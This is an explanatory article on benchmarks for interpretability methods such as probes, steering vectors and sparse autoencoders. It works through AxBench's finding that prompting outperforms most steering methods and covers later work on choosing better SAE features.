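# Benchmarks That Test Interpretability Methods on Held-Out Concepts and Tasks

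## What do these benchmarks test, and what do they hold out?

Interpretability research studies what information a neural network represents and how it computes an output from an input. Its methods are used to detect something in a model, such as a topic or a false statement, and to change what the model does. Since 2024, several research groups have published benchmarks for these methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of data, tasks and scoring rules that anyone can use to test a method, so results from different laboratories can be compared. Many of the benchmarks include baselines, which are ordinary techniques that a new method has to beat to show its worth. They also hold out some material, which is used only to test a method and not to train or tune it.

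Many of the methods under comparison are ways to detect a concept in a language model or to make the model write about it. A baseball detector, for example, uses only the model's internal numbers as it reads a passage to classify whether the passage is about baseball. Researchers can also run the detector in reverse to make the model write about baseball.

### Hidden vectors and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden vector, or activation. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama2-7B, whose hidden vectors have 4,096 entries.

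Almost all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it has read. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a rescaling step:

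$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector halfway through the layer, after attention has added its output. The hidden vector is a running total called the residual stream. After layer 20, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added, which is why so many methods read from it or write to it.

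Information in these models flows only forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of the word "bar", whose hidden vector cannot reflect whether the rest of the sentence is about closing time or metal. The baseball detector has the same problem with "The bat flew into the stands" and "The bat flew into the cave". The hidden vectors are identical before the last word, so the detector has to score every token and combine the scores, for instance by taking the highest.

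Each of the 4,096 entries (neurons) usually responds to several unrelated concepts rather than to a single one such as baseball, perhaps because models store more concepts than they have entries. Researchers therefore look for directions, which combine many entries. A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1, and the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far a hidden vector $h$ points along it. For example, if baseball has the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a toy model with only two entries, a token with hidden vector (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

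A feature is a part of the hidden vector, often a direction, that represents one concept. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the feature change the model's behaviour accordingly. Detection tests check the first condition, and steering tests check the second. Whether concepts really are directions is still an open question. Some clearly behave that way, while others seem to occupy curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces. The survey treats the linear view as an approximation that holds in some settings.

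### Probes, steering and fine-tuning

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled hidden vectors. For baseball, the researcher collects passages, marks each as about baseball or not, runs them through the model and fits a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 on the baseball passages and near 0 on the rest. A still simpler recipe, difference-in-means (DiffMean), needs no fitting. It subtracts the average hidden vector of the other passages from the average hidden vector of the baseball passages and uses the result as the direction. Both are supervised methods, since they learn from labelled examples.

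A good probe shows that the information is present in the hidden vector, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something else. If all the baseball passages in the training set come from American newspapers and none of the others do, the probe may just detect American newspapers. A flexible enough classifier can also learn almost any labelling, so researchers use a control task, in which they assign labels at random and see whether the probe learns those too.

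Steering changes a model's output by changing its hidden vectors while it runs. The most common form adds a multiple of a direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

In the toy model, α = 5 turns the hidden vector (2, 1) into (5, 5) and raises its baseball score from 2 to 7. If the model now writes about a pitcher when asked for a poem, the direction has some causal influence on the output. The model may still ordinarily represent baseball in some other way, because adding the direction can also change the output through side effects on other features. If the strength α is too low, nothing changes, and if it is too high, the rest of the text is damaged.

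Anyone who wants a poem about baseball can also just ask for one. Prompting is therefore the obvious baseline for steering, and fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the wanted behaviour, is the other. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper form, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction made of two thin matrices:

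$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, as in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), LoRA learns 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Steering with one vector trains even fewer numbers, one for each entry in the hidden vector.

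### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Probes and DiffMean require somebody to decide in advance that baseball is worth looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find a model's features without such a decision. It is a separate small network that learns, from unlabelled text, to rewrite each hidden vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version, which in the notation used above has an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

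$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The encoder produces a list $z$ with one activation per feature, and ReLU sets every negative value to zero. The list is much longer than the hidden vector. For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on hidden vectors of 4,096 entries. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{h}$, an approximation of the original hidden vector. The loss is the approximation error plus λ times the sum of the activations, so raising λ pushes more activations to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ must keep a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could reduce its loss by shrinking all the activations and stretching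 the columns to match, without making the activations any sparser.

Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and discards the rest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

Training leaves the researcher with thousands or millions of numbered directions and no names. Jørgensen and Hansen accordingly describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Naming the features by hand would take too long, so another language model does it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out the procedure:

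1. Run the SAE over a large sample of text (theirs had 10 million tokens) and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which one feature was active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a scoring model together with new snippets, some that activate the feature and some that do not, and ask it to tell them apart.

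This is cheap, at their estimate of $200 per million features, but the labels can be wrong. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations tend to be too narrow, and those based on the whole range of activations can become too vague to mean anything. The descriptions also cover the text that activates a feature, which is not always the text the feature makes the model produce. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Anyone who picks an SAE feature for steering because it is labeled "baseball" is assuming both that text about baseball activates it and that it makes the model write about baseball.

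### How to score a detector

The usual measure for detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose the baseball detector reads four passages:

| Passage | About baseball? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a night game | yes | 0.9 |
| Story about a father's old catcher's mitt | yes | 0.4 |
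| Report of a cricket match | no | 0.6 |
| Soup recipe | no | 0.1 |

There are four ways to pair a positive with a negative. The night game scores higher than both the cricket match and the recipe. The catcher's mitt scores higher than the recipe but not the cricket match. The positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

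AUROC does not require choosing a cut-off, so it is useful for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales. But it does not account for how rare the concept is. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 might catch 90% of baseball passages and raise a false alarm on 10% of the others. In a collection of 1,000 passages with 10 about baseball, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

Steering and explanations of how a model carries out a task have no equally simple measure, and each benchmark defines its own. For steering, a judge (usually another language model) has to rate the text.

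### Why researchers wanted shared tests

Before 2024, the team that proposed a method usually also chose the task, model and measure for judging it. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) paper, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) call these comparisons "ad hoc evaluations" and doubt that the results generalise. RAVEL was created because nobody had benchmarked the methods that break hidden vectors into features, such as SAEs. Similarly, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) say they built *AxBench* because no common test compared the competing steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning.

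One problem was that different communities measured different things. In their survey, Barez and colleagues observe that researchers judged SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct hidden vectors, steering vectors by changes in behaviour, and circuits (subsets of a network's components said to carry out a task) by how much of the behaviour they recover. All three can be used to steer a model, but their scores cannot be compared. Barez and colleagues also criticise hand-picked examples and missing baselines. A paper could present a few striking features without showing whether a linear probe would have worked better.

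An SAE's dictionary is also hard to evaluate because nobody knows the language model's true features to check it against. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the field relies instead on proxy measures, which can themselves be wrong.

### What "held out" can mean

The material a benchmark holds out limits how demanding the test can be, and benchmarks differ widely in what they hold out. There are at least five levels of held-out material.

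The mildest kind of held-out test uses new examples of a known concept. A baseball detector, for example, is trained on some baseball passages and tested on others. AxBench tests supervised methods this way. For each of 500 concepts, they receive 144 training examples, half of them positive, and are tested on about 72 new ones. Wu and colleagues made the detection test harder by adding passages that resemble the concept but are not instances of it, which the training data lacks. For baseball, this might be a passage in which "pitch" refers to a musical note.

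A benchmark can also hold out entities or prompt wordings. For example, the detector might train on passages about the Yankees and the Red Sox and be tested on passages about the Cubs. RAVEL, which covers the attributes of cities, Nobel laureates and other entities, has two splits. One divides the entities into 50% for training, 25% for development and 25% for testing, and uses the same prompt templates throughout. The other divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. Neither split tests new entities in new templates. In one task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a model must work out who received an object. The private test for this task uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data.

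Holding out a whole concept is a much stronger test. For example, a method is trained on labelled examples of cricket, chess and volcanoes, then has to detect or produce baseball without any labelled baseball passages. An ordinary probe can't be tested this way because it needs labelled examples of the concept it detects. *HyperSteer* (2025) can, because it trains a single network to turn written descriptions into steering vectors. It reports results separately for descriptions used in training ("held-in") and new ones ("held-out").

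Whether a concept counts as "held out" depends on the method. A supervised method tested on 500 concepts in AxBench trains separately on each one, so only the test examples are new. That is a fair test of whether a baseball probe recognises baseball in fresh text, but it doesn't test how the method would do on concepts for which nobody has written examples. SAEs receive no concept labels during training, so in that sense every concept is new to them. But AxBench drew its concepts from the published labels of the SAEs it tested, so each concept already had a feature with the right name. Prompting needs no training examples, though the underlying model has already read about baseball. A single ranking doesn't show that the methods start with these different kinds of help.

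Whole tasks can be held out as well. For example, a method developed only on topic detection might be tested on finding the parts of a model that calculate a batting average. Mueller and colleagues chose two of their four tasks because the field had studied them extensively, and the other two, both multiple-choice question answering, because it had not. They feared that years of work on the same few tasks had produced methods that suit only those tasks. Each task still comes with a training set, on which users fit their method before the test, so the task is held out only from the method's design. Once a benchmark is public and people start to develop methods on it, the designs gradually become tuned to its tasks too.

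Finally, a benchmark can hold out a model. A baseball direction from one model is useless in another, because the entries of their hidden vectors do not correspond. The method for finding the direction can carry over, so the test is to run it unchanged on a model its designers did not work with. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the last of which had received little attention in this field. A weaker test holds out a layer of the same model. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their labelling procedure for SAE features on layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B and kept layer 17 for the test. They also used posts from eleven question-and-answer forums and kept four of them (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics) out of the tuning, but not the sports forum, where users can tag a post "baseball".

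### The main suites

- **RAVEL** (February 2024), by Huang and colleagues: changing one attribute of an entity in a model, such as a city's country, without disturbing the others.
- **AxBench** (January 2025), by Wu and colleagues: detecting concepts in text and steering a model towards them, with prompting and fine-tuning as baselines.
- **SAEBench** (March 2025), by Karvonen and colleagues: eight measures of the quality of an SAE.
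- **Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB** (April 2025), by Mueller and colleagues: locating the components and the variables with which a model carries out four tasks.
- **CE-Bench** (September 2025), described in *CE-Bench* (2025): a contrastive test of how interpretable SAEs are.
- **BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task** (November 2025), described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025): a community-wide competition on the two tracks of MIB.
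- **SynthSAEBench**, which Chanin used in May 2026: artificial hidden vectors built from 16,384 known features, so that an SAE's dictionary can be checked against the truth.
- **A multi-dimensional suite for steering** (October 2026), described in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026): steering methods against two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning.

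## Can interpretability methods steer a model as well as prompting or fine-tuning does?

For getting a chosen concept into a model's answers, prompting has beaten most methods that edit hidden vectors. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues reported this from a small experiment in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (November 2024). Two months later, AxBench repeated the comparison with 50 times as many concepts and added fine-tuning as a baseline.

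Bhalla and colleagues chose ten topics that a single word or name can express, such as chess, coffee, yoga and San Francisco, and tried to steer GPT2-small, Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b towards them. The models continued 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", for 30 tokens each. The researchers counted an edit as successful if the topic word appeared, and had another model rate the text's coherence from 1 to 10. When they turned up an SAE's yoga feature, Gemma2-2b wrote that the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted was "a yoga class in a tree". When they turned it up further, the model repeated the same few words.

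The best edits came from the logit lens, which uses the matrix that turns a model's last hidden vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It therefore has a direction for "yoga" without any training. When the text had to stay within one point of its normal coherence, the logit lens and a trained variant succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time on GPT2-small and Llama2-7b. Prompting Llama2-7b to keep talking about the topic worked nearly every time, given enough tokens, but it was the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions. Prompting worked less well on Gemma2-2b, and Bhalla and colleagues considered it infeasible on GPT2-small. Single-word topics also suit the logit lens, because it has no direction for an idea like "sarcastic apologies".

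Some of the edits failed for reasons that matter for AxBench too. One SAE feature labeled "references to coffee" sometimes represented beans instead. The probes classified their test sentences with 100% accuracy, but steering with their directions worked poorly. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes learned accidental patterns in the training sentences.

### How AxBench works

AxBench uses two models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, and edits each at two layers: 10 and 20 in the smaller model, 20 and 31 in the larger. That gives four settings. In each one, Wu and colleagues followed the same steps:

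1. **Pick the concepts.** GemmaScope is a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and its features have short labels written by a language model. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of these labels. A typical label reads like "descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge".
2. **Write the training examples.** For each concept, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 72 ordinary instructions while working the concept in. Another 72 examples pair instructions with ordinary answers.
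3. **Fit the methods.** Each supervised method trains on those 144 examples, separately for each concept.
4. **Generate text.** The steered model answers ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a standard set of requests to chatbots. Methods that add a vector do this at 14 different strengths.
5. **Choose a strength.** The strength with the best average score on five of the ten instructions becomes the method's setting for that concept.
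6. **Test.** The score that counts comes from the other five instructions.

A method that adds a vector therefore produces 140 answers per concept, or 70,000 per setting, and its reported score is calculated from 2,500 of them.

For the supervised methods, AxBench holds out examples and instructions, but not concepts. A baseball vector, for example, is trained on answers that mention baseball, then has to bring baseball into answers to new requests at a strength already chosen on five other prompts. This checks that the vector has not just memorised its training answers and that the strength works beyond those five prompts. Only an experiment in the appendix tests unseen concepts. Wu and colleagues also chose training settings, such as learning rates, on ten concepts that overlap with the 500 used for evaluation, though ten concepts can hardly change an average over 500.

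### How AxBench scores an answer

GPT-4o mini also judges the answers, scoring each one 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria: whether the concept is present, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The instruction score is lenient by design. It measures only whether the answer is on the right topic, so a wrong answer can get full marks.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept score $c$, the instruction score $i$ and the fluency score $f$:

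$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

with $S = 0$ if any of the three is 0. Suppose the instruction is to explain how to boil an egg and the concept is baseball. A fluent answer that is full of baseball and only loosely about eggs might get (2, 1, 2):

$$S = \frac{3}{0.5 + 1 + 0.5} = 1.5$$

A fluent history of the World Series that never mentions eggs gets (2, 0, 2). Its harmonic mean is 0, while its ordinary average would be 1.33. A perfect recipe without baseball gets (0, 2, 2) and also scores 0. The harmonic mean therefore prevents a method from scoring well when the output ignores the user's request or when the method has no effect.

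Under this formula, an answer scores 0 if it gets a zero on any of the three criteria, and otherwise scores 1 (for three 1s), 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Published averages therefore show roughly how many answers passed all three criteria. If a method averages 0.2, between 10% and 20% of its answers passed all three, and the rest got a zero on at least one.

AxBench's results depend heavily on its model judge, and such judges don't always agree with people. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared human ratings of 1,200 texts with those of a model judge, using a 0-to-2 scale similar to AxBench's. Agreement was adequate on concept and fluency but weaker on instruction following, mostly because of 176 texts that people rated 1 and the judge rated 2. If AxBench's judge is similarly lenient, some overall scores of 1.5 would become 2. Answers with a zero on any of the three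 measures would still score zero overall, and these zeros are the reason most of the vector methods score low.

### The competitors

Most of the methods in AxBench steer by adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden vectors at one layer. They differ in where the vector $v$ comes from.

**DiffMean** takes it straight from the averages. If $P$ is the set of hidden vectors from the positive examples and $N$ the set from the negative ones, then

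$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h \in P} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h \in N} h$$

This recipe includes no test of what happens when the vector is put back into the model. The **probe** has the same limitation, because its weight vector $w$ is trained to tell the two sets apart and then used unchanged as $v$.

A **supervised steering vector** starts from the output instead. Training adds $v$ to the hidden vectors, measures how likely the model then is to write the answers that contain the concept, and adjusts $v$ to make them likelier. For an instruction $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

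$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_t \log p\,(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\; h \leftarrow h + v)$$

**ReFT-r1**, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains one vector to detect and to steer at once. For each token $j$, it computes how far the hidden vector points along $v$ and sets negative values to zero. It then averages the $k$ largest of these activations and adds that multiple of $v$ at every token:

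$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot h_j), \qquad \tilde{h}_j = h_j + \bar{a}\,v$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average of the top $k$ activations. The loss is the supervised steering vector's loss plus a penalty on all activations outside the top $k$. The penalty makes the vector activate on only a few tokens, much as an SAE feature does. At test time, a chosen strength α replaces $\bar{a}$.

The **SAE** method needs no training examples. It takes the feature whose label supplied the concept and uses its decoder column as $v$. **SAE-A** uses the training examples to pick the feature in the dictionary that best separates positive from negative examples, measured by AUROC. If the feature labeled as baseball actually responds to stadiums, SAE-A can find another feature that detects baseball better.

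**LoReFT** is more flexible than adding a fixed vector. *ReFT* (2024) defines it as

$$\tilde{h} = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ are a few directions at right angles to each other, $Rh$ is the hidden vector's current score along each of them, and $Wh + b$ is the target score for each, which LoReFT learns to compute from the hidden vector. LoReFT moves the hidden vector to the target scores and changes nothing outside those directions. In the toy model from earlier, with the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the hidden vector (2, 1) has a score of 2. If the target is 7, LoReFT moves it to (5, 5), as adding the direction with α = 5 would. But if a hidden vector already scores 7 and its target is 7, LoReFT leaves it unchanged, while the fixed addition would raise its score to 12. In the design that *ReFT* describes, LoReFT edits the hidden vectors of only a few tokens at the start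 and end of the prompt, and the model then writes its answer without further edits.

**LoRA** and **full fine-tuning** train on the same concept data but change the model's weights. For the **prompt** baseline, GPT-4o mini uses the concept's label to write an instruction telling Gemma to refer to the concept, even where it seems out of place. This instruction comes before the user's request in Gemma's input. Prompting uses none of the training examples and has no steering strength to tune.

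### The results

The table gives the mean overall scores, on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Mean | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
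| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only on the 2B model and only on 20 concepts, so its mean is not comparable with the other methods' means. On the 2B model, prompting averages 0.715, LoReFT 0.712 and LoRA 0.639.

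The prompt row also gives a rough idea of the noise. A prompt does not act on a particular layer, so its two scores on the 2B model, which are 0.033 apart, can differ only because of the concepts, the instructions and chance. By that standard, prompting and LoReFT are tied on the 2B model, and SAE and SAE-A are tied in every setting.

On the 9B model, prompting does much better than the other methods. Its average score rises by half, to 1.074, while LoReFT reaches only 0.771 and LoRA and ReFT-r1 score slightly lower than on the smaller model. Prompting's lead grows from almost nothing to 0.30 over LoReFT, and from 0.14 to 0.56 over ReFT-r1. This is probably because the larger model follows instructions better, which helps prompting directly but does little for steering vectors. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that steering vectors catch up as models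 grow.

The SAE scores are low in absolute terms. A mean of 0.165 implies that at least 83% of the answers scored zero on at least one criterion. For prompting, the same reasoning gives a share between 11% and 55%.

Wu and colleagues also compared each method with the SAE concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win. The win rates were 94.5% for prompting, 81.8% for ReFT-r1, 58.7% for DiffMean and 48.8% for SAE-A. DiffMean's average is 45% higher than the SAE's, but its win rate is only modestly above 50%. This is probably because both methods fail on many of the same concepts, and DiffMean gets its advantage from a minority on which it works well.

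Wu and colleagues' choice of steering method does not seem to explain the SAEs' poor results. They added the chosen feature's direction to the hidden vector, whereas other researchers often use clamping, which means running the hidden vector through the SAE, fixing the feature at a high value and decoding the result. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping, and on average it did worse than addition, although it improved on the 9B model.

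The SAE-A result is harder to dismiss, because choosing the feature with labelled data greatly improves its score on AxBench's separate detection test but does not improve steering. The gap is larger for probes, which are among AxBench's best detectors but score 0.098 on steering. Bhalla and colleagues also found that their perfectly accurate probes steered poorly, so a detection score alone is not enough to choose a steering vector.

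### Why turning up the strength does not help

A vector that fails to bring in the concept might just need a larger α. Wu and colleagues plotted the concept score against the instruction score at each of the 14 strengths. For every method, the instruction score fell steadily as the strength rose. The concept score mostly kept rising at the later layers, but at the earlier layers it rose and then fell, as the text became so damaged that the concept was lost too.

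In the egg recipe example, with made-up scores, a low strength produces a normal recipe, which gets (0, 2, 2) and scores 0 overall. A medium strength produces an answer that compares the pot to a dugout, which gets (1, 1, 2) and scores 1.2 overall. A high strength produces a stream of baseball words, which gets (2, 0, 1) and again scores 0 overall. The best strength is between the low and high ones, but for a poor vector there may be no strength at which all three scores are above zero. ReFT-r1 had the best trade-off of the methods in the plot, with the highest concept score at any given instruction score.

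The right strength also varies between vectors, so somebody has to search for it each time. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this search takes hundreds of generated answers per vector and that small changes in strength can alter the result. They attribute part of the damage to adding the vector at every token of the prompt and the answer, and they propose training the strength together with the direction.

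The strength of the vector during training also matters. The supervised steering vector has almost the same training objective as ReFT-r1, but it averaged only 0.026 in AxBench, the worst score of any method. It is trained with the strength fixed at 1, which Bao and colleagues say does not produce effective vectors.

### Is prompting a fair opponent?

Jørgensen and Hansen note that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because Google trained Gemma to follow instructions. Google put a great deal of effort into that training, but nobody trained Gemma to respond sensibly to a vector added at layer 20. The jump in prompting's score from the 2B to the 9B model fits this objection, since prompting benefits from every improvement in instruction training.

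How much the objection matters depends on what steering is for. If the goal is just to make a chatbot mention baseball, it doesn't matter why prompting works, and AxBench clearly shows that prompting works better than steering vectors. But losing to a prompt proves little about whether a vector captures the model's own representation of baseball. Comparing the vectors with each other is more informative for that question.

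The SAE scores poorly in that comparison because of its vectors, not because it steers with a single direction. At test time, DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and the SAE all add a multiple of one vector at one layer, and only the vector differs. At layer 10 of the 2B model, this edit reaches 91% of the prompt's score with the ReFT-r1 vector but 25% with the SAE's. The same layer therefore contains much better steering directions than the SAE's labelled features usually provide.

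An SAE learns its directions without labelled examples, whereas ReFT-r1 needs them for every concept. Wu and colleagues tried to narrow that advantage by releasing dictionaries of ReFT-r1 and DiffMean directions that are about as large as an SAE's dictionary. Supervised dictionaries of that size are practical because a language model writes the examples, but they still contain only the concepts that someone listed. The team that designed ReFT-r1 also built the benchmark and tuned the competing methods.

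AxBench leaves open whether the SAEs lacked good steering directions or the labels led to the wrong ones being chosen. SAE-A does not answer this question, because it selects features by what they detect rather than by how they affect the model's output. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also ranks steering methods, now includes SAE entries that select features in other ways and score well above the original 0.165.

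## Does the steering result hold with better features and better training?

Later work has raised AxBench scores a great deal. Choosing better SAE features raised the SAE's score to two to three times the original, although part of that gain comes from changes in the scoring. With better training, steering vectors match prompting on concepts from their training data and beat it in a few settings, but prompting still does better on concepts absent from that data.

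### Choosing features by what they make the model write

AxBench chose SAE features by their labels. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this often picks the wrong feature. They separate input features, which respond to a concept in the text the model reads, from output features, which make the model write about it. Their test has three steps:

1. Apply the logit lens to the feature's direction and list the 20 tokens it favours most. For a baseball feature, these might include "baseball", "inning" and "pitcher".
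2. Take up to 100 sentences that activate the feature, and find the token in each on which it is most active. The share of these tokens that are on the list is the input score.
3. Give the model the neutral opening "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and measure how likely the model now is to continue with a token from the list. This gives the output score.

For the third step, let $r$ be the rank of the listed token that comes highest in the model's prediction, $p$ its probability, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

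$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

Suppose the prompt is "In my experience," and amplifying a baseball feature makes "baseball" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8. The output score is then about 0.8, because the model would hardly ever continue the prompt that way without the amplification. The test takes about six seconds per feature and needs no labelled examples.

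One feature at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it at a high strength made the model continue "She saw a" with "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 for the word "hair" has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. Across both Gemma-2 models, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. The few features that scored high on both tended to produce neighbouring words. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses".

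Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's SAE test on Gemma-2-9B and discarded features whose output score fell below a threshold.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench score | 0.630 | 0.401 |

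The filter clearly helps at layer 20. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 came from the rerun, before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that their different sample of instructions or the instability of a model judge may explain the rerun's higher score. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, whereas AxBench used GPT-4o mini.

Arad and colleagues also average the scores in a way that raises them. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the criteria for each answer and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues first average each criterion over a concept's five test answers and then take the harmonic mean. This never gives a lower result and often gives a higher one. Suppose one answer talks about baseball but ignores the request, scoring (2, 0, 2), and another follows the request but ignores baseball, scoring (0, 2, 2). AxBench gives both answers 0. Averaging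 first gives (1, 1, 2) and an overall score of 1.2, although neither answer both talks about baseball and follows the request. The safe comparison is therefore between the filtered and unfiltered reruns, and the apparent win over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is weak evidence.

The filter also discards concepts together with their features. ReFT-r1 and prompting are graded on all 500 concepts, while the filtered SAE is graded only on those it can steer towards. In a random sample of features from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. Someone who wants one of the discarded concepts still has no vector for it. The experiment does show that SAEs contain some much better steering directions than AxBench's average suggested, and that a test that takes little compute can find them.

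### Do more interpretable features steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested many researchers' assumption that an SAE with clearer features would also be better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's score for how well a feature's written description predicts which new passages activate it. They measured steering on 100 features per SAE, using AxBench's procedure.

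Wang and colleagues found a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42) between how interpretable SAEs were and how well they steered. This is the number of SAE pairs that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and disappeared among those with 500 or more.

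Wang and colleagues also propose a rival to the output score. It measures how peaked the model's next-token prediction is, using the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

The researchers amplify each feature and keep those that change $C_k$ a lot in either direction. This measures only how strongly a feature affects the output, not what the feature is about. Mean steering scores on Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.133 without selection to 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with the new measure. On Gemma-2-9B, they rose from 0.142 to 0.255 and 0.289. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

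With features selected this way, interpretability no longer predicted the percentage gain from selection (correlation −0.07). This doesn't rule out that interpretable features still steer better than obscure ones after selection, because the gain is relative to each SAE's own starting score, and an SAE that steered badly at first has more room to improve.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best choice for steering. SAEs sometimes split one concept between several features, and adding features that resemble a probe's direction can help.

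### Labels from people instead of a language model

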